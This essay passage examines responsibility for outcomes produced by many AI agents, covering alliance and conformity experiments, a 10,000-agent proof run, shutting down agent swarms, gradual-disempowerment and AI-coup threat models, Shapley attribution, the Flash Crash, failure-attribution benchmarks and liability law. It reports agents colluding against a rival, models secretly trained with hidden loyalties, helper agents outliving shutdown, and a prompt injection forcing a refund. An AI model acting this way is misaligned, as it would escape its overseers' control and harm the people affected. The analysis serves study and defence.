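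In another experiment, three agents, A, B and C, queued for a computer. Each had a six-hour task and then a four-hour task, but only 20 hours were available at a price they could afford. An agent that finished a task could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A used this power to help C and never B. C often returned the favour, sometimes describing this as strengthening an alliance. When the service was free, A and C tended to finish both tasks while B finished neither.

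Huang and colleagues present this as a harmful monopoly, and it did harm B. But by their own figures, nobody would have finished if everyone had waited their turn. The three longer tasks would have taken 18 of the 20 hours, leaving too little time for anyone's second task, though B would have earned something. The alliance was a response to a badly designed queue, and whoever wrote the rules could have allowed more time or changed the order.

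The same group studied conformity, in which agents defer to others instead of judging the evidence. The study's project page, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), describes a simulated clinic in which one agent recommended the treatment in the medical guidelines. Another, told to present itself as a clinician with decades of experience, recommended something else. The remaining agents followed the supposed expert in all ten runs. No single agent decided the outcome, but the researchers strongly influenced it by giving one agent the part of a senior clinician.

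They report that warnings against collusion or unfairness were often not enough, and they favour rules that the environment enforces. For example, replacing the queue's rule would work regardless of what the agents wrote about alliances.

### Ten thousand agents with one owner

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the best-known problems in mathematics, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. It proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that month, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours.

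If all the agents ran throughout, they did about a century of work between them. Nobody scripted the route to the proof or could have followed the work as it happened. The origin of the method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague at Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Even so, OpenAI had some control over the agents, because it chose the problem, supplied the computers and could have stopped the run. It could also judge the result unusually well, since a computer could check every step of the finished proof. Like a thermostat, the checker worked without anyone having to predict its input. A company that asks its agents to negotiate a contract or plan a factory has no equally reliable test.

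Stopping a large group of agents also takes some preparation. If agents can start other agents, shutting down the one in charge may leave its helpers running. Reid and colleagues advise passing the stop signal on to every helper, giving agents a time limit and capping how many can run at once. A single owner can set all of this up before the run begins. In a market with 10,000 agents and 10,000 owners, each owner could stop only their own agent, and the other agents would keep running.

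### An economy that nobody steers

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, applied this idea to a whole economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021). In Critch's scenario, companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that it gradually replaces the managers, and then most other staff. Companies that automate further can negotiate and produce faster, so they do better than those that automate less.

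The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, forming what Critch calls a "production web". At first people benefit from cheap goods. But regulators can no longer follow what the companies are doing, and even their boards cannot tell whether they still serve human interests. By the time people want to stop them, everyone depends on their products. Eventually the companies use up resources that humans need but machines do not.

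Critch calls this kind of process "agent-agnostic", because it does not depend much on who takes part. If one company refuses to automate, another takes its customers. Large groups in the naming game were similar, since replacing one agent with another copy did not change which word won.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives a broader version of the argument. Economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI can do these things more cheaply, that need disappears. A government that gets most of its income from AI companies, for instance, has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. People could still vote, but withdrawing their labour would give them little influence.

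Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one area to worsen losses in others. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and those laws could then make it easier to replace workers. This could happen if each company or government kept making the choices that help it compete, without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning the outcome.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the pressure on each company to the conclusion that companies are collectively helpless. A company that slows down alone may well lose to its rivals, but a law that slows them all down equally would not put any of them at a disadvantage. Competition between countries makes such laws harder to agree on, though not impossible. The production web scenario also assumes that owners lose control of their own companies. If the software reliably did what the owners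 wanted, including telling them the truth and stopping when asked, they would have a better chance of acting before it was too late.

### A few people with many agents

AI systems that reliably obey pose a different danger. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. In the past, anyone attempting this needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they could refuse. A leader whose army and civil service consisted mainly of obedient AI systems would not have to persuade so many people.

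The danger remains even if AI systems don't openly obey a country's leader. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and the model might then spread through the government and armed forces while appearing to follow the law. A small group might also keep the best systems for itself and use them to plan, develop weapons or break into computers far more effectively than its opponents. Davidson and colleagues therefore want outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the most powerful systems.

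This idea is almost the opposite of the claim that nobody will be in control. The Navier–Stokes run is a harmless example of why this idea is plausible. A company with 10,000 human mathematicians would have had to recruit them, pay them and keep them interested in the problem, and any of them could have quit.

### Evidence that would favour each view

Both arguments begin with AI replacing human workers and officials, so evidence that companies and governments need fewer people would not support one over the other. They differ on how much freedom the people at the top still have.

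The case for gradual disempowerment would be stronger if powerful people repeatedly tried to change course and failed, for example if the owners of several large companies wanted to keep humans in charge of important decisions but each gave up after losing business to more automated rivals. It would be stronger still if changes of management or government made little difference, or if owners could no longer find out why their companies acted as they did. The case would be weaker if a common rule kept humans in charge for years and participants didn't abandon it to get ahead.

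Evidence for concentration of control would include a widening gap between the systems that a few organisations use themselves and those available to everyone else. It would also include the discovery of a hidden loyalty in a widely used model, or a leader using AI to carry out orders that human staff had refused. The danger would be smaller if rival companies and governments kept roughly equal systems and could inspect one another's.

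The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 fits the second view better, because a single government order quickly led to it. But it involved one government, one company and products that customers could replace. Withdrawing agents that ran a country's food supply would be a harder test, because the government might be able to give the order but not withstand the consequences.

Both processes could also happen together. A small group might use AI to take over a country, and competition with other countries could then force it to hand one decision after another to AI. Most citizens would lose their influence in the takeover, and the new rulers could lose theirs later.

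## Tracing an emergent outcome to its causes

Step 5 of the argument is that if nobody controls an outcome, it can't be attributed to anyone. As a claim about causes, this is easy to test, because people often investigate events that nobody controlled. They usually find many causes. It is harder to work out how much each cause contributed, and the answer can depend on the method.

### Taking one cause away

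On the counterfactual view of causation, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. An investigator compares what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different. This comparison works well for a single cause but gives strange results when causes combine.

Suppose a florist orders the same roses from two growers, in case one fails to deliver. Two AI agents are looking for savings. Agent A cancels the first order, and agent B, which has no record of this, cancels the second. Either cancellation alone would have been harmless, but together they leave the shop without roses on Valentine's Day, and it loses £100. Since keeping either order would have prevented the loss, each agent seems to have caused the whole £100, which makes £200 in all.

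The opposite can happen too. If two agents each send the shop's confidential price list to a rival, and either leak alone would cost the shop £100, then removing one leak would not prevent the loss, so by the same test neither agent caused it.

### Sharing out the loss

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a way of dividing a total among everyone who contributed to it. The calculation imagines the agents acting one at a time, in every possible order, and assigns each agent the loss it adds when its turn comes. An agent's share is its average over all the orders. For the cancelled roses, there are two:

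| Order | Loss A adds | Loss B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | £0 | £100 |
| B, then A | £100 | £0 |
| Average | £50 | £50 |

For the leaks, whichever agent goes first adds £100 and the other adds nothing, so the shares are again £50 each. In general,

*share of agent i = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]*

where *S* is the group of agents that come before *i* in a given order and *v* is the loss that a group would cause by itself.

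The shares always add up to the total loss. Agents that make the same difference get the same share, and an agent that never makes a difference gets nothing. These are reasonable requirements, but the method also gives every order equal weight, whatever order the agents acted in. The result also depends on how the investigator counts the agents. If A's owner splits A's work between one agent that drafts the cancellation and another that sends it, the loss now occurs only if all three agents act. Each gets a third, and that owner's share rises from £50 to about £67, although the shop has lost the same roses in the same way.

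The equal shares also don't show the florist that stopping one of the cancellations would have saved the whole £100, while stopping one of the leaks would have saved nothing.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the same calculation to divide blame among the steps of an AI agent's run, where chance plays a part. One test used an artificial run that failed only if two steps both went wrong. Each step had a 30% chance of going wrong if the agent chose again. Failure was certain if both bad choices were kept. Redrawing one choice cut the chance of failure to 30%, and redrawing both cut it to 9%. Each step seems to account for 70 percentage points on its own, which adds up to 140, but redrawing both removes only 91. The Shapley value for each step is the average of its effect when redrawn first (100 − 30 = 70 points) and when redrawn second (30 − 9 = 21 points), which is 45.5 points. Shah's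 program estimated 44 and 45.

An investigator needs to know what each possible group of agents would have done, including groups that never acted alone. With 20 agents there are over a million groups, so programs such as Shah's try a random sample of orderings of the agents instead.

### Weather without an author

Nobody controls the weather, but climate scientists can estimate how much human activity has changed the odds of a particular kind of event. They compare its probability in today's climate, *P1*, with its probability in a climate without human-caused warming, *P0*. The fraction of attributable risk is

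*1 − P0/P1*

Suppose warming has raised the yearly chance of a very strong hurricane on some coast from 1% to 4%. The fraction of the risk attributable to warming is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. Over 400 years in today's climate, the coast could expect 16 such hurricanes, compared with 4 without the warming. The warming accounts for 12 of the 16, though nobody can identify which 12. The fraction does not mean that warming supplied three-quarters of any storm's wind.

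Project Stormfury lacked a comparison of this kind for the storms it seeded. Climate scientists cannot observe an unwarmed world either, but they can estimate what it would be like from past records and simulations. Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, did this for 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023. For each one, they averaged the temperature over the affected area and dates, then did the same for other years back to 1950. They fitted a statistical model in which the likely local temperatures rise as the planet warms. The model gave the heatwave's probability at the actual global temperature and at the 1850–1900 average. They then repeated the calculation with climate simulations.

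Warming made all 213 heatwaves hotter and more likely. It made the median heatwave of 2010–2019 about 200 times more likely. It made the June 2021 heatwave in the western United States about 3.1°C hotter and, on the central estimate, more than 10,000 times more likely, though the lower end of the confidence interval was only seven times. A few decades of records are enough to show that such a rare event has become more likely, but not to measure the increase precisely.

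Quilcaille and colleagues then traced part of the warming to 180 fossil fuel and cement producers, including companies and states. They ran a simple climate model with and without each producer's emissions. The 180 producers accounted for 0.67°C of the 1.30°C of warming by 2023 and about half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity. The 14 largest contributed about as much as the other 166 combined.

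Probability is harder to divide, because it doesn't rise in proportion to warming. For each producer, the researchers calculated how much the probability would fall if they removed only that producer's warming, and how much it would rise if they added only that producer's warming to a climate without the others, then averaged the two. For the florist's two agents, removing one saves £100 and adding one alone costs nothing, so the average is £50 each, the same as the Shapley value. If there were three agents and all were needed, the average would still be £50 each, or £150 in total. The method can therefore overcount, but the researchers checked that the parts added up to roughly the right total and dropped the one heatwave where they didn't.

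"Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors" claims that even the smallest producer, the coal company Elgaugol, made 16 heatwaves possible that would otherwise have been virtually impossible. This claim depends heavily on how the paper calculates each producer's effect. For example, a heatwave might have a yearly chance of 1% today, 0.998% without one small producer, and one in a billion before industrialisation. Removing the producer from today's climate lowers the chance by 0.002 percentage points, and adding it alone to the pre-industrial climate changes the chance by almost nothing. The average of these two effects is about 0.001 points, which is 10,000 times the original one-in-a-billion chance, so the producer counts as having made the heatwave possible. But without this producer, today's heatwave would be only 0.2% less likely.

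Another objection is that physics does not determine who should count as a cause. The study assigns to each producer the emissions from its whole chain of products, including the fuel its customers burn, but the same carbon dioxide could be assigned to the drivers who burned the petrol or to the countries they live in. The data are also uneven. The emissions records cover about 75% of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement, and only nine of the 226 heatwaves in the original disaster records were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean. Quilcaille and colleagues also warn against inferring a share of the damage directly from a share of the risk, because two equally hot weeks can kill very different numbers of people, depending on how exposed and vulnerable they are.

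These objections affect how much blame each producer gets, but they do little to weaken the finding that warming made the heatwaves more likely. No producer chose or controlled any of the heatwaves.

### The Flash Crash

Records of financial markets are far better than records of the atmosphere. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 998.5 points, or more than 9%. The sociologist Christian Borch puts the loss at about $1 trillion and notes that most of the fall happened in four and a half minutes.

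The two US regulators responsible published a joint report that September. It focused on the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors were already nervous about government debt in Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it held, according to extracts on TraderPlanet. Officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, according to the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

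The company used a program to sell the contracts. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the contracts sold. It finished in about 20 minutes. The company's earlier sale of the same size took price and time into account and lasted more than five hours.

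Among the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they rarely held more than three or four thousand contracts at a time, so they soon began selling too. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the combined selling drove the E-mini down by about 3%. The firms also traded rapidly with one another, which regulators compared to passing a hot potato. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200.

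All this trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its rule was to sell 4,500 in the next. If the volume doubled, so did the program's sales, even when the same firms were trading the same contracts back and forth and few new buyers had arrived.

At 2:45 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with the recovery. It had an interest in doing so, but the timing supports its claim. The fund's program was still selling as prices rose, so its sales alone were not enough to keep the market falling.

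Meanwhile, the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many traders had withdrawn, leaving some shares with only placeholder offers at absurd prices. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their values moments before. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

### Who caused it?

The regulators concluded that the large sale had triggered the crash, but others soon disputed this. CME Group reported in a letter to the regulators that traders had exchanged 5.7 million E-minis that day, about 1.6 million of them in the hour of the crash. The fund's sale was therefore about 1% of the day's trading and 5% of the hour's. These shares make the sale look less important, but even a small share of trading can matter when buyers are scarce.

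According to Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Eric Hunsader, who ran a market data company, blamed a different sale, in which somebody sold about 3,000 contracts at once, working down through ten levels of buyers' prices. He said this forced so many related prices to change that the computers processing them could not keep up.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the trading records of that day and the three before it. They found that the high-frequency traders traded in the same way as usual while prices fell. In an earlier version, they sorted over 15,000 accounts into six groups and concluded that these firms had not triggered the crash but had made prices more volatile. Several of the researchers worked for or advised one of the regulators, so their work was not a fully independent check on the official account.

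In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, partly from a house in Hounslow. US prosecutors charged him with 22 crimes. They accused him of spoofing, which means trying to mislead others about supply or demand by placing orders that the trader intends to cancel.

The US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes one of Sarao's programs. It typically placed five sell orders a little above the market price and moved them within about half a second whenever that price changed, so that they stayed above it. The orders were therefore unlikely to go through, but other traders saw what looked like many sellers and lowered their prices. Sarao could then buy at the lower price. He used the program about 14 times on 6 May 2010. While it was active, its orders made up on average more than 20% of all the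 sell orders waiting in the E-mini market.

Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, citing his help in identifying other market cheats (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020). He had already spent four months in jail.

The facts Sarao admitted do not include causing the crash, and the spoofing charge concerned a day in 2014. The admitted facts also suggest that his orders could not have caused the crash alone. He switched the program on about 3,653 times over several years, including on the two days before the crash, when nothing similar happened. He may still have contributed on 6 May by making an unsettled market appear to have even fewer buyers.

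Several of these explanations could be true at once. If the crash needed anxious traders, a program that ignored the price and firms that quickly resold whatever they bought, then removing any one of these might have prevented it, just as keeping either order would have saved the florist's roses. Investigators could list the trades in order and say who made them, and they identified a seller, its program's rule and a man who had deceived other traders that day. But they could not rerun the afternoon without the fund's sale, or without Sarao, to see how others would have traded, so how much each contributed is still disputed.

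### Finding the agent and the step

When a team of AI agents fails at a task, developers can ask another model to read the log and identify which agent went wrong and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

They called an error decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps to fit, would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contained several decisive errors, they counted the earliest as the cause. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the causes, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them.

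The best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time, while the best method for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time. More than a year later, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The short runs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

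| Correct answers | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Best method with GPT-4o, 2025 | 54% | 26% | 55% | 9% |
| Best of five newer models, October 2026 | 67% | 52% | 82% | 39% |

Different models came first in different columns. The scores for long runs are all multiples of 1/28, so they probably come from only 28 runs. The comparison with 2025 is rough because the tests were not identical. The improvement in finding the step is still large, but even the best model got it wrong in most of the long runs.

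Some models may have more of the necessary information than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a small Qwen model, and the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short runs. When they asked the model itself to check the steps one at a time, it found the right one in only 13%.

Which agent is to blame can also depend on the rule for assigning blame. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, and correcting either mistake would have saved the run. Zhang and colleagues would blame the first agent because its error came earlier. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame the checker because the run could still recover until the check failed. The Shapley value would assign half the blame to each. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues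 that such failures often have several valid explanations, and reports that models do well when the scoring accepts more than one. Low scores on a benchmark that permits only one answer may therefore partly reflect defensible answers that were marked wrong.

### Testing a cause by changing it

A model that only reads a log can mistake something that accompanied a failure for its cause, just as people in Savannah blamed dry ice for turning a hurricane that had already begun to turn. Researchers can avoid this mistake by inserting the error themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures that its creators made by inserting one error into a successful run. They kept only the runs that failed because of the error. The cause of each failure is therefore certain, though inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

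Developers can also go back to a real failure and change one step. Shah's example is a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, sends the money and writes a polite confirmation. The harm occurs when the agent sends the money, after it has already made the decision.

For each step in a run, Shah's program has the model choose again and lets the run continue from there, many times over. An early, irrelevant step can seem important in this test because the model also remakes every later choice. The program therefore picks the last step at which choosing again makes a measurable difference. In the refund example, that step is the decision. Shah checked the method only on artificial cases with known answers.

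*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) presents a larger system that monitors agents while they work. It records their actions and messages in a log that nobody can secretly alter. The system looks for events that help predict later ones, divides responsibility among the agents using a sampled version of the Shapley value, and then changes the rewards or behaviour of those it ranks as most responsible. Alqithami ran 87,480 simulations of two tasks, mostly with up to 100 agents. When 10% of the agents were hostile, the agent ranked most responsible was the correct one 97% of the time on average.

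This result shows that attribution can work in a large group, but the conditions were favourable because the simulation contained known culprits. Harm that arises from ordinary agents reacting to one another, as in the pricing experiments, may have no such culprit. The links in Alqithami's log show that one event helps to predict another, which is weaker evidence than changing the first event and observing the second. Finding suspects was also easier than stopping the damage, since harmful interactions typically fell by about 12%.

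### Why records matter

A developer can save everything a program receives and does, then run it again with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a storm. In a test on 220 failures from three agent systems, Chen and colleagues found that better records helped trace failures much more than reruns did. When a model had only what the agents had written, it found the step that caused the failure 17% of the time. This rose to 30% when it also had the agents' instructions, the messages they had received and information about how the system worked. Letting the model rerun parts of the system raised it to 33%.

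A rerun is useful only if it restores the original situation, which is hard to do. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 moments from runs in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each moment and continued with the same fixed rules, without any language model. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original. That number rose to 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

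The cause was that the saved files did not record how far the original run had got through its "random" numbers, which a computer usually takes from a long fixed sequence. The restored runs started the sequence again from the beginning, so their tools failed at different moments. Once the researchers saved the position as well, all 24 matched. Before that, five restored copies of each moment had always agreed with one another, so anyone who compared only the copies would have thought the method worked.

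### When the advantage disappears

An exact rerun may be impossible with a large language model because, as Shah notes, a model hosted by a provider can vary its answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Developers can instead repeat the run many times and compare probabilities, as climate scientists do. Suppose an agent fails in 60 of 100 reruns from a certain point, but in only 15 of 100 when a misleading email is removed from its history. The fraction of failures attributable to the email is 1 − 15/60, or 0.75. Unlike climate scientists, the developers can produce both sets of runs themselves.

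Without complete logs, developers may not be able to start tracing a failure to its cause. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of the failures in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, because the logs contained only the agents' outputs. An agent's output can look the same whether it ignored its instructions or followed bad ones.

Reruns also become less reliable when an agent has affected people or systems outside the test. A developer can simulate a bank, but cannot know exactly how a customer would have replied to an email that the agent never sent. Investigators faced the same difficulty with the traders of May 2010.

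Tracing an outcome is harder when the agents involved have separate owners. If a company's chatbot and an airline's booking agent together buy the wrong ticket, the company can rerun only its own chatbot, and the airline may have replaced its agent's model since. Outsiders then have to rely on indirect signs, such as the timing of posts on Moltbook, which turned out to be weak evidence of who had written them. Owners could avoid much of this difficulty by agreeing to keep their agents' inputs, model versions and tool results, and to share them after a loss.

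## Who is responsible for outcomes nobody chose

Step 5 can also mean that nobody has to answer for an outcome that nobody controlled. Two well-known philosophical arguments suggest that sometimes nobody is responsible, either because too many people took part or because a machine did something that none of the people involved could foresee.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) and returned to it in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). He starts from a common view of moral responsibility, in which a person is responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In a large organisation, many people contribute to a decision, and most can claim not to meet one of these conditions. After an accident caused by a faulty valve,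 the engineer who approved the valve may say that a colleague would have approved it anyway. The manager may say that they did not know about the valve, and the director may say that they had no choice because of the budget. If all these excuses are valid, people's decisions caused the accident but nobody is responsible for it.

Thompson thinks most such excuses are bad. "Someone else would have done it" excuses one person by pointing to others, who could all use the same excuse. He therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing no other act had been enough to produce that outcome. By this test, each of the two agents that leaked the florist's price list caused the loss, although stopping only one would not have prevented it.

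He is equally strict about ignorance as an excuse. Executives can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they foresaw that mistakes of that kind were likely, perhaps because staff were under pressure to finish quickly. The same standard would suit an AI developer, which can seldom predict a particular wrong answer but often knows what kinds of mistake its model makes. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options. Regulators may have had to allow risky drilling in deep water, for example, but they could have made the oil companies spend more on safety.

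Thompson admits that after an oil spill or a financial crisis, investigators can blame each person for their own mistakes and find that the total blame is still far smaller than the damage. He proposes that organisations appoint overseers in advance to look for dangerous procedures and get them changed, so that after the next failure everyone would know whose job it had been to prevent it. The overseers would have to be independent and know the organisation well, which is difficult because inside knowledge often comes from friendly colleagues.

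Investigators may also have their own reasons for not naming anyone. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals in its report, and one of its chairs later said that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. An official report that blames only "the system" is therefore weak evidence that no individual was at fault.

### The responsibility gap

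Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines that learn create a different problem. The argument has five premises:

1. People are responsible for something only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. The instructions for a conventional machine give its operator this control. The operator therefore answers for harm if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer answers if it does not.
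3. A learning machine changes its behaviour while people are using it, so neither party can check in advance what it will do.
4. Neither party therefore has enough control to be responsible for that behaviour.
5. Society will not give up learning machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Matthias concludes that there will be more and more harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. One example is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer chose a suitable learning method and installed it correctly, but could not have predicted this wait.

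Premise 4 repeats the mistake in step 3 of the argument from emergence by treating control as the ability to predict each action. The manufacturer could have added a rule that any call more than three minutes old gets the next free lift. That rule would work whatever the lift had learned. Matthias accepts that manufacturers may know how often their machines fail, but dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that a given machine will work. But a manufacturer can decide whether a known failure rate is acceptable without such a guarantee. Premise 3, like Minai's point about learning, applies less to a model whose weights stay fixed after training.

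Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* the lift if it did not properly explain the dangers. Matthias treats this as a separate matter, but it suggests an obvious reply. Nobody chose the half-hour wait, but the manufacturer chose to sell a lift that learns by trial and error, and the building's owner chose to install it. They can be responsible for those decisions even if they did not foresee the result.

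Responsibility can also come with a role. A ship's captain may have to answer for a collision that happened while the captain was asleep, because answering for the ship is part of the job. Thompson's overseers would have this kind of role.

### Organisations as agents

A third possibility is to hold the organisation itself responsible. Suppose three directors must decide whether to release an AI agent, and agree to do so only if it is both safe and useful.

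| | Is it safe? | Is it useful? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | yes | yes | yes |
| Second director | yes | no | no |
| Third director | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the company goes by the majority's answers to the first two questions, it will release the agent, although two of the three directors think it should not. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases like this in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that an organisation can hold views that differ from those of most of its members. They consider an organisation fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand the reasons on each side and controls which option it takes. A company can meet these conditions even if no individual in it could have prevented the release. List and Pettit also argue that blaming only individuals can leave a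 shortfall of responsibility, much like the one Thompson found.

Thompson doubts that it matters much whether an organisation is really a moral agent, since a court can fine it either way. He worries more about blaming only the organisation, because then the manager who ignored a warning and the engineer who gave it are either both guilty or both excused.

An objection to all these replies is that people may be punished for things they could not prevent. When a court fines a company, shareholders and employees who had nothing to do with the decision may lose money. A captain or an overseer may take the blame despite having done everything possible.

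The objection that people should not be held responsible for what they could not prevent is a serious one against prison and moral condemnation, but a weaker one against compensation. If a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg, someone has to bear the cost. Leaving it with the pedestrian also makes a person pay for something they could not prevent, and the pedestrian did not choose to use the robot, earn money from it or have much opportunity to insure against it. It can therefore be fair to make the company pay the hospital bill even if no one there deserves blame.

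### Normal accidents and moral crumple zones

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that operators cannot foresee, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next with little chance to intervene. One of his main examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small failures combined and misled the operators. By "normal" he meant that accidents are built into such a system, even if they are rare.

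Critics have replied that complexity and coupling are hard to measure, and that some organisations run dangerous systems, such as the flight decks of aircraft carriers, with very few accidents. But even if Perrow is right, people who know that a system will sooner or later have a serious accident are still responsible for deciding to build it or keep it running. Perrow himself thought that some systems, including nuclear power, were too dangerous to keep.

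In practice, the blame often falls on someone with much less power. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. US safety investigators found that the car's software had failed to identify her correctly and that Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking during automated driving. They also found that the safety driver had been distracted by a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was clearly at fault, but so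 were the people who relied on one person doing a monotonous job to catch the software's mistakes.

Companies that use AI agents can create the same problem by requiring a human to approve every action. An employee who must approve 500 actions an hour has about seven seconds for each, so the approval adds very little control but gives the company someone to blame.

### Liability without proof of control

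The law often makes people pay for harm whether or not they could have controlled it. Under strict liability, a party such as the manufacturer of a defective product must pay for certain kinds of harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under vicarious liability, one party pays for another's wrongdoing because of their relationship. An employer, for instance, usually has to pay when its driver carelessly hits a cyclist while making deliveries. Vicarious liability is harder to apply to AI agents because it normally requires that the employee did something legally wrong, and the law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person who can do wrong.

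Strict liability is easier to extend, and *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) does so. It applies to products that come onto the EU market after 8 December 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider any ability it has to keep learning after its sale.

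An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that they are likely. According to the explanatory notes in the text from the Council of the European Union, someone who sues over an AI system need not explain how it works inside. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

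The directive also defines control much more broadly than Matthias does. A manufacturer keeps control of a product if, for example, it can supply software updates. As long as it has control, it remains liable for defects that appear after the sale, including those caused by a machine-learning algorithm. Learning in use therefore does not free manufacturers from responsibility under these rules, although Matthias thought it would.

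A manufacturer can still escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. Proving that the manufacturer itself failed to notice the defect is not enough. A surprising behaviour such as emergent misalignment might have qualified for this defence before researchers described it, but would be much less likely to qualify now. EU countries can remove the defence for particular types of product, so this remaining gap in liability is partly a political choice.

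The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It would not help the florist whose agents cancelled the roses, because it does not cover a business's lost sales.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under a California law, AB 316, anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect in January 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46.

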